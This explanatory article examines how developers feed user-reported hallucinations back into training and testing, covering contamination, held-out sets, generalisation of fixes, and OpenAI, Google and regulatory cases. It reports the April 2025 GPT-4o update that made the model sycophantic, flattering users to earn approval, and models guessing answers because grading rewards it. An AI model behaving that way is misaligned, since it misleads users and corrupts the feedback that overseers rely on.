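# Feeding reported AI hallucinations back into training and testing, and whether the fixes generalise

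## What a hallucination is and how a reported one can change a model

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

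Developers learn of many hallucinations from user reports, which they can use to train the next model, test it, or both. Training adjusts the whole model by small amounts rather than replacing a single faulty part, so correcting one answer may change thousands of others or none, and nobody can tell which from the corrected answer alone.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include any inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta, prefer a narrower definition, which covers only output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer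 Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues class it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. The distinction is useful for designing tests, but users who flag answers cannot see the training data and will report the Tokyo answer along with the invented birthdays. Collections of reported hallucinations therefore follow the broad definition, whether or not their owners intend it.

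### Errors about the world and errors about a document

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with GPT-4 in 2023, distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An open-domain hallucination, such as the wrong birthdays, is a confident false statement about the world made without reference to any particular text. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the user tells the model to work only from a given text and the model adds something that the text does not contain. If a summary of an article includes a casualty figure that is not in the article, the error is closed-domain, even if the figure is correct.

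Academic papers more often use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, which do not match OpenAI's pair. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source document and an extrinsic error as one that adds material nobody can verify against it. The made-up casualty figure is extrinsic by that definition but intrinsic by that of Bang and colleagues, who include unsupported additions to a supplied text in that category. OpenAI's terms are easier to apply to a report from the public because they depend only on whether the user asked the model to stay within a text. They also affect how a reviewer checks the report, since a closed-domain error can be checked against the supplied text, while an open-domain error requires looking for evidence elsewhere.

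### How developers train and test a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that nothing in this text labels sentences as true or false. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows consistent patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that saw a person's birthday only once in pretraining, or never, has little to go on except what dates generally look like.

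Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with answers that human trainers wrote. The model learns to imitate those answers.

Writing example answers is slow and comparing answers is easier, so developers also ask people to rank several answers to the same question. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these rankings. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI followed this sequence for GPT-4. The reward model predicts what the rankers prefer, so it favours true answers only to the extent that the rankers checked whether answers were true.

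To find out whether any of this worked, the developer needs a test set, which is a collection of questions with a way to grade the answers. The grader may be a person or another model. A held-out set is a test set that the developer keeps out of training and also out of every decision about training. If a team tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that scores best on a set, it has fitted its choice to that set, even if none of the questions were in the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one way to handle this. The company used one group of human exams to design its procedure for testing the model, then reported results on another group. NIST (2026), the United States standards institute, has begun a programme that tests models from volunteer developers on data those developers never see.

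Overfitting is improvement on the cases used for training or selection that does not hold on new ones. A common cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which often happens by accident. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public test collection, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left out that result. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and online discussions of test questions as contamination, as well as exact copies. The problem has not faded with time. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public models that had only been pretrained. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval together with their reference solutions, none of which appeared in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for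 9%.

### One report through the whole loop

Suppose a Norwegian bridge engineer named Johanne Tveit was born on 2 November 1874. A user asks a chatbot for a short biography of her, and the answer is good except for her date of birth, which it gives as 14 March 1871. The user, who has the parish register, marks the answer as bad and types that the date is wrong. A reviewer at the company checks the register and confirms the report. The company now has a prompt, a false answer and a correct one. OpenAI used flagged ChatGPT conversations of this sort when it prepared GPT-4.

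(a) The case becomes a training example. The company can fine-tune the next model on the prompt and the corrected biography, or train the reward model to prefer the corrected biography to the original. It also has to decide whether the correction should give Tveit's right date of birth, which adds a fact to the model, or say that the date is uncertain without giving one. The second kind of correction is meant to teach the model abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing, when it lacks a fact.

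(b) The case becomes a test question. The company keeps the prompt out of training and adds it to a flagged set, a test set of prompts on which people reported an earlier model's answer as false. If the next model gives 2 November 1874, something other than this report produced the improvement, perhaps better pretraining data or a more cautious style of answering. One correct answer proves little, because answers vary between attempts, as Kalai's three birthdays did. A few hundred such questions, each asked several times, would begin to provide useful evidence about the model.

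(c) The case becomes both a training example and a test. The company trains on the corrected biography and later gives the new model the same prompt, which it answers correctly. The model may have become more reliable about dates, or it may have stored this one answer. It would pass either way, so the pass is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The same holds with more cases. Suppose the company has 1,000 confirmed reports, trains on all of them, and finds that the new model answers 950 correctly. The model could score this 95% whether its error rate on all other biographies had fallen from 30% to 10% or stayed at 30%. A low score would show that the training had failed even on its own examples. This is why software engineers keep regression tests, which are stored past failures that they rerun on each new version to check that an old fault has not come back. A regression test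 does this well, but it cannot measure how often the model errs on other cases.

Experiments with deliberate contamination give an idea of how much it can inflate test scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a small open model. One was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of the questions in six mathematics and science tests, 13,735 examples in all. The average score on those six tests was 42.5% for the clean version and 53.3% for the contaminated one. On one of the tests, Minerva Math, the contaminated version scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

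Less exposure can be enough. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), including a single copy of a mathematics test in the pretraining data reduced models' error below the minimum that the researchers had estimated for unlimited computing power on clean data. Those models were tiny by current standards, and further training on fresh text diluted the effect, so the result does not transfer directly to a commercial chatbot. Both studies concern mathematics or science questions, and neither measures hallucination. But the mechanism they demonstrate is general, and using a flagged set for both training and testing creates the conditions for it.

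### Four levels at which a fix may hold

The obvious remedy is to ask the new model a different question from the reported one. How different it should be depends on what the developer wants to claim, and it helps to distinguish four levels.

| Level | What the tester asks | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same prompt | The original request for a biography of Tveit | The model reproduces the correction |
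| 2. Rewording | "In what year was the engineer Johanne Tveit born?" | The correction survives a change of wording |
| 3. Other facts of the same kind | Birth dates of other little-known engineers | The model has become more accurate on this type of question |
| 4. Habit of answering | Questions on any subject where the model lacks the answer | The model abstains where it used to guess |

Success at level 2 matters because users will not repeat the reported prompt word for word, and a correction that works for only one phrasing is close to useless. But even a correction that works across phrasings fixes only one fact.

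Level 3 is harder to reach because one fact may contain no information about similar facts, as Tveit's birthday contains none about anyone else's. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from this: if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Other errors involve a general rule. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials, when the correct answer is one. A model that learned to go through a word letter by letter would get other words right as well. Whether a correction can spread to similar questions therefore depends partly on whether the same rule answers them.

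*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) makes the boundary between levels 2 and 3 less clear. The researchers fine-tuned open models on items that matched test questions in content but not in wording. Accuracy on unseen questions from the same test rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 to 11 points when these items made up a realistic share of the training data. Most of the gain disappeared on different tests of similar skills. Similarly, if a developer trains on half of a flagged set and tests on the other half, the score on the held-out half may rise more than accuracy does elsewhere. The size of the effect could be quite different for factual errors, because the collections the researchers searched for duplicates included programming tests, and writing a program is unlike recalling a date.

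Level 4 requires no new facts. OpenAI's article compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but it made almost three times as many errors. When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for the older one. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which change in training was responsible, but it does show that error rates can fall steeply while the number of correct answers hardly changes.

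Grading affects this level more than the others. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and abstaining has none, so training towards such a test favours guessing. Penalising every error has the opposite fault, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate but would be useless. Evidence of success at level 4 therefore needs to include both the number of errors avoided and the number of correct answers lost.

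### Three views of the practice

Supporters hold that reported failures are some of the best material a developer can get for training and testing, because they come from real use and show where a model fails its users. Sceptics reply that the reports cover only a small fraction of what a model can get wrong, and that fixing them leaves most hallucinations in place. A third group argues that tests built from an earlier model's failures overstate progress. OpenAI cautions in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on one such test, which covers disallowed content, do not represent average use.

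## How organisations collect reports and turn them into data

Before a reported hallucination can change a model, someone has to collect the report, check it, and rewrite it in a form that training or testing software can use. Some reports are lost at each step, and not at random, so the cases that reach a training or test set can differ a good deal from the errors the model makes.

### Where the reports come from

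Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. Clicking is quick, so a popular product can collect many of these ratings, but a thumbs-down does not identify a false sentence. The user may have disliked the length or tone. A written flag, like the note that Johanne Tveit's date of birth was wrong, takes more effort but shows the reviewer which claim to check.

Companies also pay people to find errors. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. Experts can catch mistakes that ordinary users would miss, but the questions they invent may not resemble the ones users ask.

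Many users never press a feedback button but object in their next message, and software can search stored conversations for these objections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, did this with two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. They first labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting rephrased requests and requests for more detail as feedback, as well as complaints about errors. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages from users contained feedback, as did 43 of 74 in LMSYS. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for the feedback. About 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback, and it found only about 36% of those the researchers had marked.

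Automatic detection can also work without the user's reaction. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the unreleased model write a new final answer to each, and using another model to label those answers for problems, including fabricated facts. This can catch errors that no user noticed. However, the labelling model's mistakes also enter the data, and OpenAI cautions that this model is less precise when it looks for fabricated facts.

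Businesses that build products on a model have their own logs, and can use the failures they find there to write tests or to fine-tune a model. OpenAI advises them to write their own tests, especially before they move to a new model. However, it closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

Finally, fact-checkers publish errors they find in chatbots' answers, and people file legal complaints when chatbots make false statements about them. These reports are few, but they usually come with evidence and someone willing to defend the correction in public.

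### Deciding whether the model was wrong

When a user flags an answer as false, someone still has to check whether it is. A parish register is enough to settle the Tveit case, but a complaint about a tax rule or a drug interaction may need an expert, and some claims have no accessible record at all. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4, it reviewed conversations that users had flagged as not factual and wrote a set of factual answers where it could. A set built this way leaves out the errors that reviewers could not resolve, so it over-represents facts that are easy to look up.

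Much raw feedback is not about errors. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used one model to extract objections from real conversations and another to decide whether each objection should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the objection applies only to that user. The second model kept 47.9% of the objections. A person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and did not know enough about the subject to judge the remaining 6.7%.

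A correction can also go out of date. The name of a country's prime minister may be right when the reviewer confirms it and wrong by the time the next model is ready, so a stored report needs a date as well as an answer.

The company must then remove personal data. OpenAI describes the flagged conversations in its GPT-5.6 hallucination test as de-identified, and says that it filters its training data to reduce personal information. Removing names can make a hallucination report unusable, because the question often depends on the name. If a reviewer replaces "Johanne Tveit" with "a person", nobody can check the date of birth or put the question to the next model. Reviewers can often keep the name of the person asked about and delete the user's own details. This does not work when users ask about themselves, and false statements about private individuals are among the most harmful a chatbot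 can make. OpenAI does not explain in the system card how it handles such cases.

### One report in six forms

Once a reviewer has confirmed the Tveit report, the company can store it in at least six ways.

| Form | What the company stores | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer | The original prompt and a biography with the date 2 November 1874 | Fine-tuning |
| Better-and-worse pair | The original and corrected biographies, with the corrected one marked as better | Training a reward model |
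| "I don't know" target | The original prompt and a biography that describes the date of birth as uncertain | Fine-tuning towards abstention |
| Prompt with a grader | "When was Johanne Tveit born?", the correct date and a scoring rule | Reinforcement learning |
| Test question | The same question and correct date, kept out of training | Estimating how often the model errs |
| Regression test | The original prompt and a check for the old error, 14 March 1871 | Detecting the return of a known fault |

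If a reviewer corrects a date in a biography, fine-tuning on the corrected version makes every word of it more likely, not just the date. If the reviewer also shortened the text or made it more formal, the model learns those changes too.

A better-and-worse pair has a similar weakness. In the usual method, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the estimated probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

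P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose the reward model scores the corrected biography at 1.0 and the original at 0.2. The formula gives a probability of about 69% that people prefer the corrected one. Since the reviewer did prefer it, training widens the gap between the scores. The calculation doesn't record that the date was the reason for the preference. If corrected answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Pairs are therefore safest when the two answers differ only in the false statement.

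An "I don't know" target avoids adding a fact to the model, which matters because fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may itself encourage guessing. But it isn't a good target for every model. If the company later adds digitised parish registers to its pretraining data, the next model may be able to give Tveit's birthday correctly, and the stored example would train it to answer "I don't know" instead.

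For reinforcement learning, the company needs a way to grade the model's responses but doesn't need to write an ideal one. It might award 1 point for the correct date, 0 for abstaining and −1 for any other date. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is more than zero only if *p* exceeds one half. A short question is much easier to grade than a whole biography, which would require checking dozens of statements, but it no longer reproduces the conditions of the original error. A model may abstain when asked directly for a date of birth and still invent one when writing a biography, since biographies normally begin with one.

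The same answer can fail a test question but pass a regression test. If the next model gives Tveit's birth date as 9 May 1869, it fails the test question because the date is wrong, but it passes a regression test that checks only for a repeat of 14 March 1871. On conversations that users flagged, OpenAI records whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it reported a bigger improvement over GPT-5.5 in repeated errors than in errors overall.

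### OpenAI's procedure for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* was the first detailed public account of a developer turning reported hallucinations into training data. OpenAI treated open-domain and closed-domain errors differently. For open-domain errors, which are errors about the world in general, it collected real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, added comparisons labelled by people, and used the data to train its reward models.

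For closed-domain errors, where the model must keep to a supplied text, OpenAI did not need users at all. It had GPT-4 produce the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt. For example, it summarises a news article about a bridge collapse and writes that three people died, although the article contains no casualty figure.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it finds none, the procedure moves on. Here it lists the three deaths.
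3. GPT-4 receives this list as well and rewrites the summary without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 checks the rewritten summary in the same way. If it finds no hallucinations, the procedure saves the original and the rewrite as a worse-and-better pair. Otherwise it repeats the process, up to five times.

OpenAI mixed these pairs into the training data for the reward model. The procedure has two strengths: it can run on as many prompts as the company can afford, and the two answers in each pair should differ mostly in the hallucination, because the better one is a rewrite of the worse one.

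Its weakness is that the same model writes, checks and approves the answers. If GPT-4 does not detect a kind of unsupported statement, no pair will correct it, and OpenAI describes the new answers as free of hallucinations only "according to GPT-4". Self-checking is more plausible for summaries than for birthdays, because the model can compare a summary with the article in its input. If the model has not learned Tveit's birth date, it has nothing to compare its answer with. This explains why OpenAI still depended on users and labellers for open-domain errors.

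The company reported that its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a public test, from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. It did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had entered the data used in this later stage of training, so contamination may account for part of the gain. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model resists popular falsehoods, which is a different problem from knowing obscure facts.

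In 2023, OpenAI used flagged conversations for testing as well as training. It compared the model's answers with factual answers its reviewers had written for those conversations. OpenAI did not say whether it had kept the training and test cases separate. In the main technical report, it cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no further details of how it built its datasets or trained the model.

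### Tests submitted by the public

OpenAI released Evals, free software for writing and running tests of language models, along with GPT-4. In the launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the company invited everyone to test its models and submit the most interesting examples. Contributors could usually pick a ready-made template and supply only the questions and answers. One kind of template had a model grade the answers. As an example, OpenAI provided ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 had failed. The company said it used Evals to identify shortcomings and prevent regressions. It also said the payments company Stripe used the software to measure the accuracy of a tool that answers questions about Stripe's documentation.

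In its instructions for *Evals* contributors, OpenAI said that its staff reviewed submissions when considering improvements to future models. For a limited time, it also offered access to GPT-4 in return for good submissions. Evals was an effective way to report failures because each submission included prompts, correct answers and a grading method, so anyone could rerun it.

The submissions are not held-out sets, because the staff consult them when deciding what to improve. The collection was also public, so its questions could accidentally enter later pretraining data, as parts of BIG-bench entered GPT-4's.

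OpenAI later offered a hosted version of Evals but has since wound it down. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets*, existing users' tests became read-only on 31 October 2026, and the company scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that lets them store tests beside their own software and rerun them automatically whenever they change it. This suits regression tests well, but the results stay with the customer, so OpenAI learns of a failure only if the customer reports it.

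### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used its hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block launches directly. It promised that in future it would treat hallucination as a possible reason not to release a model.

The GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 lists information that users provide or generate among the sources of OpenAI's training data. OpenAI also tests the model on conversations in which users flagged statements by earlier models as factually wrong. It does not say whether it removed these conversations from the training data, or whether anyone confirmed that the flagged statements were false. If OpenAI trained on the test conversations, its results have the weakness of situation (c) in the Tveit example.

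OpenAI does publish this kind of information about other tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used prompts designed to trick the model into giving dangerous help. Another model, acting as the attacker, wrote the prompts, and half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its account of the model's alignment tests to specify which ones it had built after training. OpenAI could make a similar statement about flagged conversations in a sentence or two.

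If forty people flag Tveit's date of birth and the company randomly assigns half of all its reports to training and half to testing, no conversation will appear in both halves, but the date of birth almost certainly will. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test questions can raise scores considerably, so keeping individual conversations apart is not enough. The company would have to group the reports by the fact or subject they concern and use each whole group for either training or testing.

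### What reports miss

The number of reports about a topic depends on more than the number of errors. Roughly,

reports = answers × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about recent football matches and 10,000 about nineteenth-century engineers, and 10% of the answers on each subject are wrong. If users notice half of the football errors and 1% of the errors about engineers, and report one in ten of those they notice, the company receives 50 reports about football and one about engineers. The model is equally unreliable on both subjects, but a flagged set built from these reports would hardly test its answers about engineers. In practice the gap would be even wider, because far more people ask about football.

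The share of errors that users notice can also change over time. OpenAI warned in 2023 that GPT-4 made false statements in more convincing ways than earlier models, partly because it surrounded them with accurate detail. The company expected users to challenge a model less as their trust in it grew and its mistakes became harder to detect. If the share of errors noticed fell by half and nothing else changed, reports would also fall by half, and a developer that counted reports would see an apparent improvement even though the model made as many errors as before.

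Some flags are wrong. A user may misremember a date, or reject a true statement about a politician they support. If nobody checks the flag, the company may train its next model to state a falsehood. Praise is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts in both of their collections. When they read samples, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In one of the collections, LMSYS, many were deliberately encouraging it to produce harmful material.

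### Training on what users say

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints are useful for training. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers for 20,000 conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. For one set of answers they gave it only the user's original request, and for another they added the rejected answer and the objection. For comparison, they also had it write new answers for 20,000 randomly chosen conversations. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers.

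They scored the models on MT-Bench, which contains 80 fairly simple two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat conversations, where higher is better and the two tests use different scales:

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
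|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with objections | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the objection shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Choosing conversations in which users had objected was not consistently better than choosing at random. Showing GPT-4o-mini the objection improved results on MT-Bench but made them considerably worse on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow clear and detailed instructions less closely.

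The experiment measured general answer quality, not hallucination, and the user objections it used included requests for a different style or more detail. Reports that reviewers had confirmed as factual errors might have worked better. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that the cases users complain about are automatically the best ones to train on.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underrate feedback because the models that grade the answers overlook the corrections. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model make four damaged versions of each, every version with a different kind of error, such as the name of one software library replaced with another. They then asked models to improve the 2,000 damaged answers, with or without feedback about the error. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with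 it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.

They then took the cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in only 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions. The figure fell to 34% on answers from real conversations, but this is less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human judgement on those answers.

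In the same study, when Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time on problems where it had needed feedback. A model tends to be a worse judge of errors it cannot find itself, which are the errors where users' reports are most valuable. A company that lets a model decide which reports are valid, or grade the resulting answers, may therefore discard some of its most useful data.

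This weakens Liu and colleagues' negative findings but does not overturn them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide good evidence that users know things missing from models' answers. They had models revise an answer when given the feedback, but did not train any model, so they did not test whether training on that knowledge improves answers to other questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

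The update reached all users on 25 April. On the evening of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had also trained the model to earn approval. A good trial result was therefore to be expected, and it could not show that the approval came from flattery.

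The thumbs signal was only one of several changes. OpenAI also mentioned new ways of using memory and fresher data, and it did not publish a test of each change by itself. The clicks in this episode were also unchecked, whereas training on a confirmed report that Tveit was born in 1874 does not reward flattery. The episode is better evidence for checking reports before training on them than for not using them at all.

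### Reports from fact-checkers

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on the claims it was investigating. Shortly before publishing each article, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini, and they asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. For example, most of the models they asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Full Fact did not state how many questions it asked, so the figures do not give an error rate.

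The repeated questions are a small natural experiment in whether models' answers improve after a fact check is published. All the models that had been wrong about the aircraft window gave the right answer after the article appeared. When asked again about a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to give a corrected answer, while two other Gemini models repeated the error. Grok also withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but in the same round of questions it wrongly answered that he was not the mayor.

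When a chatbot cited the new article, it had most likely found the correction by searching the web, with no change to the model. Such a correction can arrive within days, but it helps only if the search finds the article and the model uses it properly. It can't help with false claims that no one has investigated.

OpenAI replied that it took the examples seriously, but that Full Fact had used its interface for software developers rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. X did not respond to questions about Grok. The objections are partly reasonable, since a chatbot's website may search the web differently from its developer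 version. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so Gemini's correct answers are weak evidence of how it would handle the next false claim.

### Complaints and legal duties

The European Union's data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint with the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block all other information about them.

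Such a block is a filter around the model, so it takes effect at once and requires no retraining. But the model still contains whatever produced the false date, and a user who describes the person without using the name may still receive that date. The block also doesn't make answers about anyone else more accurate. It barely reaches the second of the four levels described in the previous section.

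In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway. ChatGPT had falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his sons, and had included true details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Fine-tuning could make this story less likely, but it would protect other people only if the fix generalised.

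The EU's AI Act covers feedback more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and obliges providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed into its later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Neither article obliges a provider to publish whether it used reported failures for training, testing or both. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

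The nearest equivalent in the United States is NIST's voluntary guidance on generative AI, published in 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. It uses the term "confabulation" for hallucination, and recommends that organisations monitor their systems after release, give users a way to report problems, and use what they learn to improve the systems.

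## The case for training and testing on reported failures

Supporters of the practice argue that a developer can write thousands of test questions and still miss the ones that matter, because users ask things that no test writer would think of. A confirmed report records a real user's question and the false answer a released model gave. On this view, a company that ignored such reports would release its next model with faults it already knew about.

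### Google and the AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for users across the United States. Within days, people were sharing overviews that advised eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a company post, *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), that Google had tested the feature widely before launch, but that nothing matched having millions of people try it with new searches. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The web had almost no serious writing on the subject, so the overview relied on satire that a geology software company had republished. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

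Reid said that Google looks for patterns among the failures instead of repairing searches one by one, and makes changes that should help broad groups of searches, including ones that nobody has made yet. In this case it made more than a dozen changes, which included better detection of nonsensical questions, for which it would show no overview, and limits on the use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice. The rock question was thus one example of a class of questions for which the web offers little besides jokes. Google was aiming for at least the third of the four levels at which a fix may hold, other cases of the same kind.

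This is a clear account of how one embarrassing answer can lead to a broad repair, but Google did not publish error rates from before and after the changes. Many of the changes affected which searches trigger an overview and which pages it draws on, so they may not have changed the language model. Reid also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, which is another reason to check reports before acting on them.

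### Tests that still separate models

Developers also want reported failures because ordinary tests become too easy as models improve. One of OpenAI's tests measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in material that it reads. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of the attacks in one version of this test, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. By the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had dropped the test because recent models scored too close to the maximum for it to rank them. The company had already had the same problem with its tests for disallowed content, and had added conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers.

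Harder tests can reveal differences between models that easier tests don't show. In OpenAI's evaluation on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly higher, at 57.0. On HealthBench Professional, which uses cases from clinicians' work, they scored 51.8 and 60.5. OpenAI found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. Neither test consists of user-flagged errors, but the comparison supports the general argument for testing where models still fail.

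Testing on flagged questions can also reveal an improvement with fewer answers. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the error rates are 2% and 1%, as they might be on easy questions, the developer has to grade about 2,300 answers from each model. If they are 40% and 20%, as they might be on a flagged set, about 80 answers from each are enough. Someone or something has to check every answer for false statements, so this saves considerable work. The calculation assumes that the new model halves the error rate on both kinds of question, but selection effects in flagged sets can make that untrue.

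### Keeping old errors from returning

Supporters also argue for regression tests because models can lose abilities between releases. In simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI found that 98.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's messages complied with OpenAI's policies. The figure fell to 82.0% for GPT-5.5 and rose to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that stopped running the test after the first good result would have missed the fall.

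Developers can weigh a regression test against other evidence when deciding whether to release a model. Before updating GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, OpenAI found that the new version scored 90.1% on simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model then in ChatGPT. It checked trials with real users, found no increase in undesirable answers, and released the update while continuing to investigate why the two results differed.

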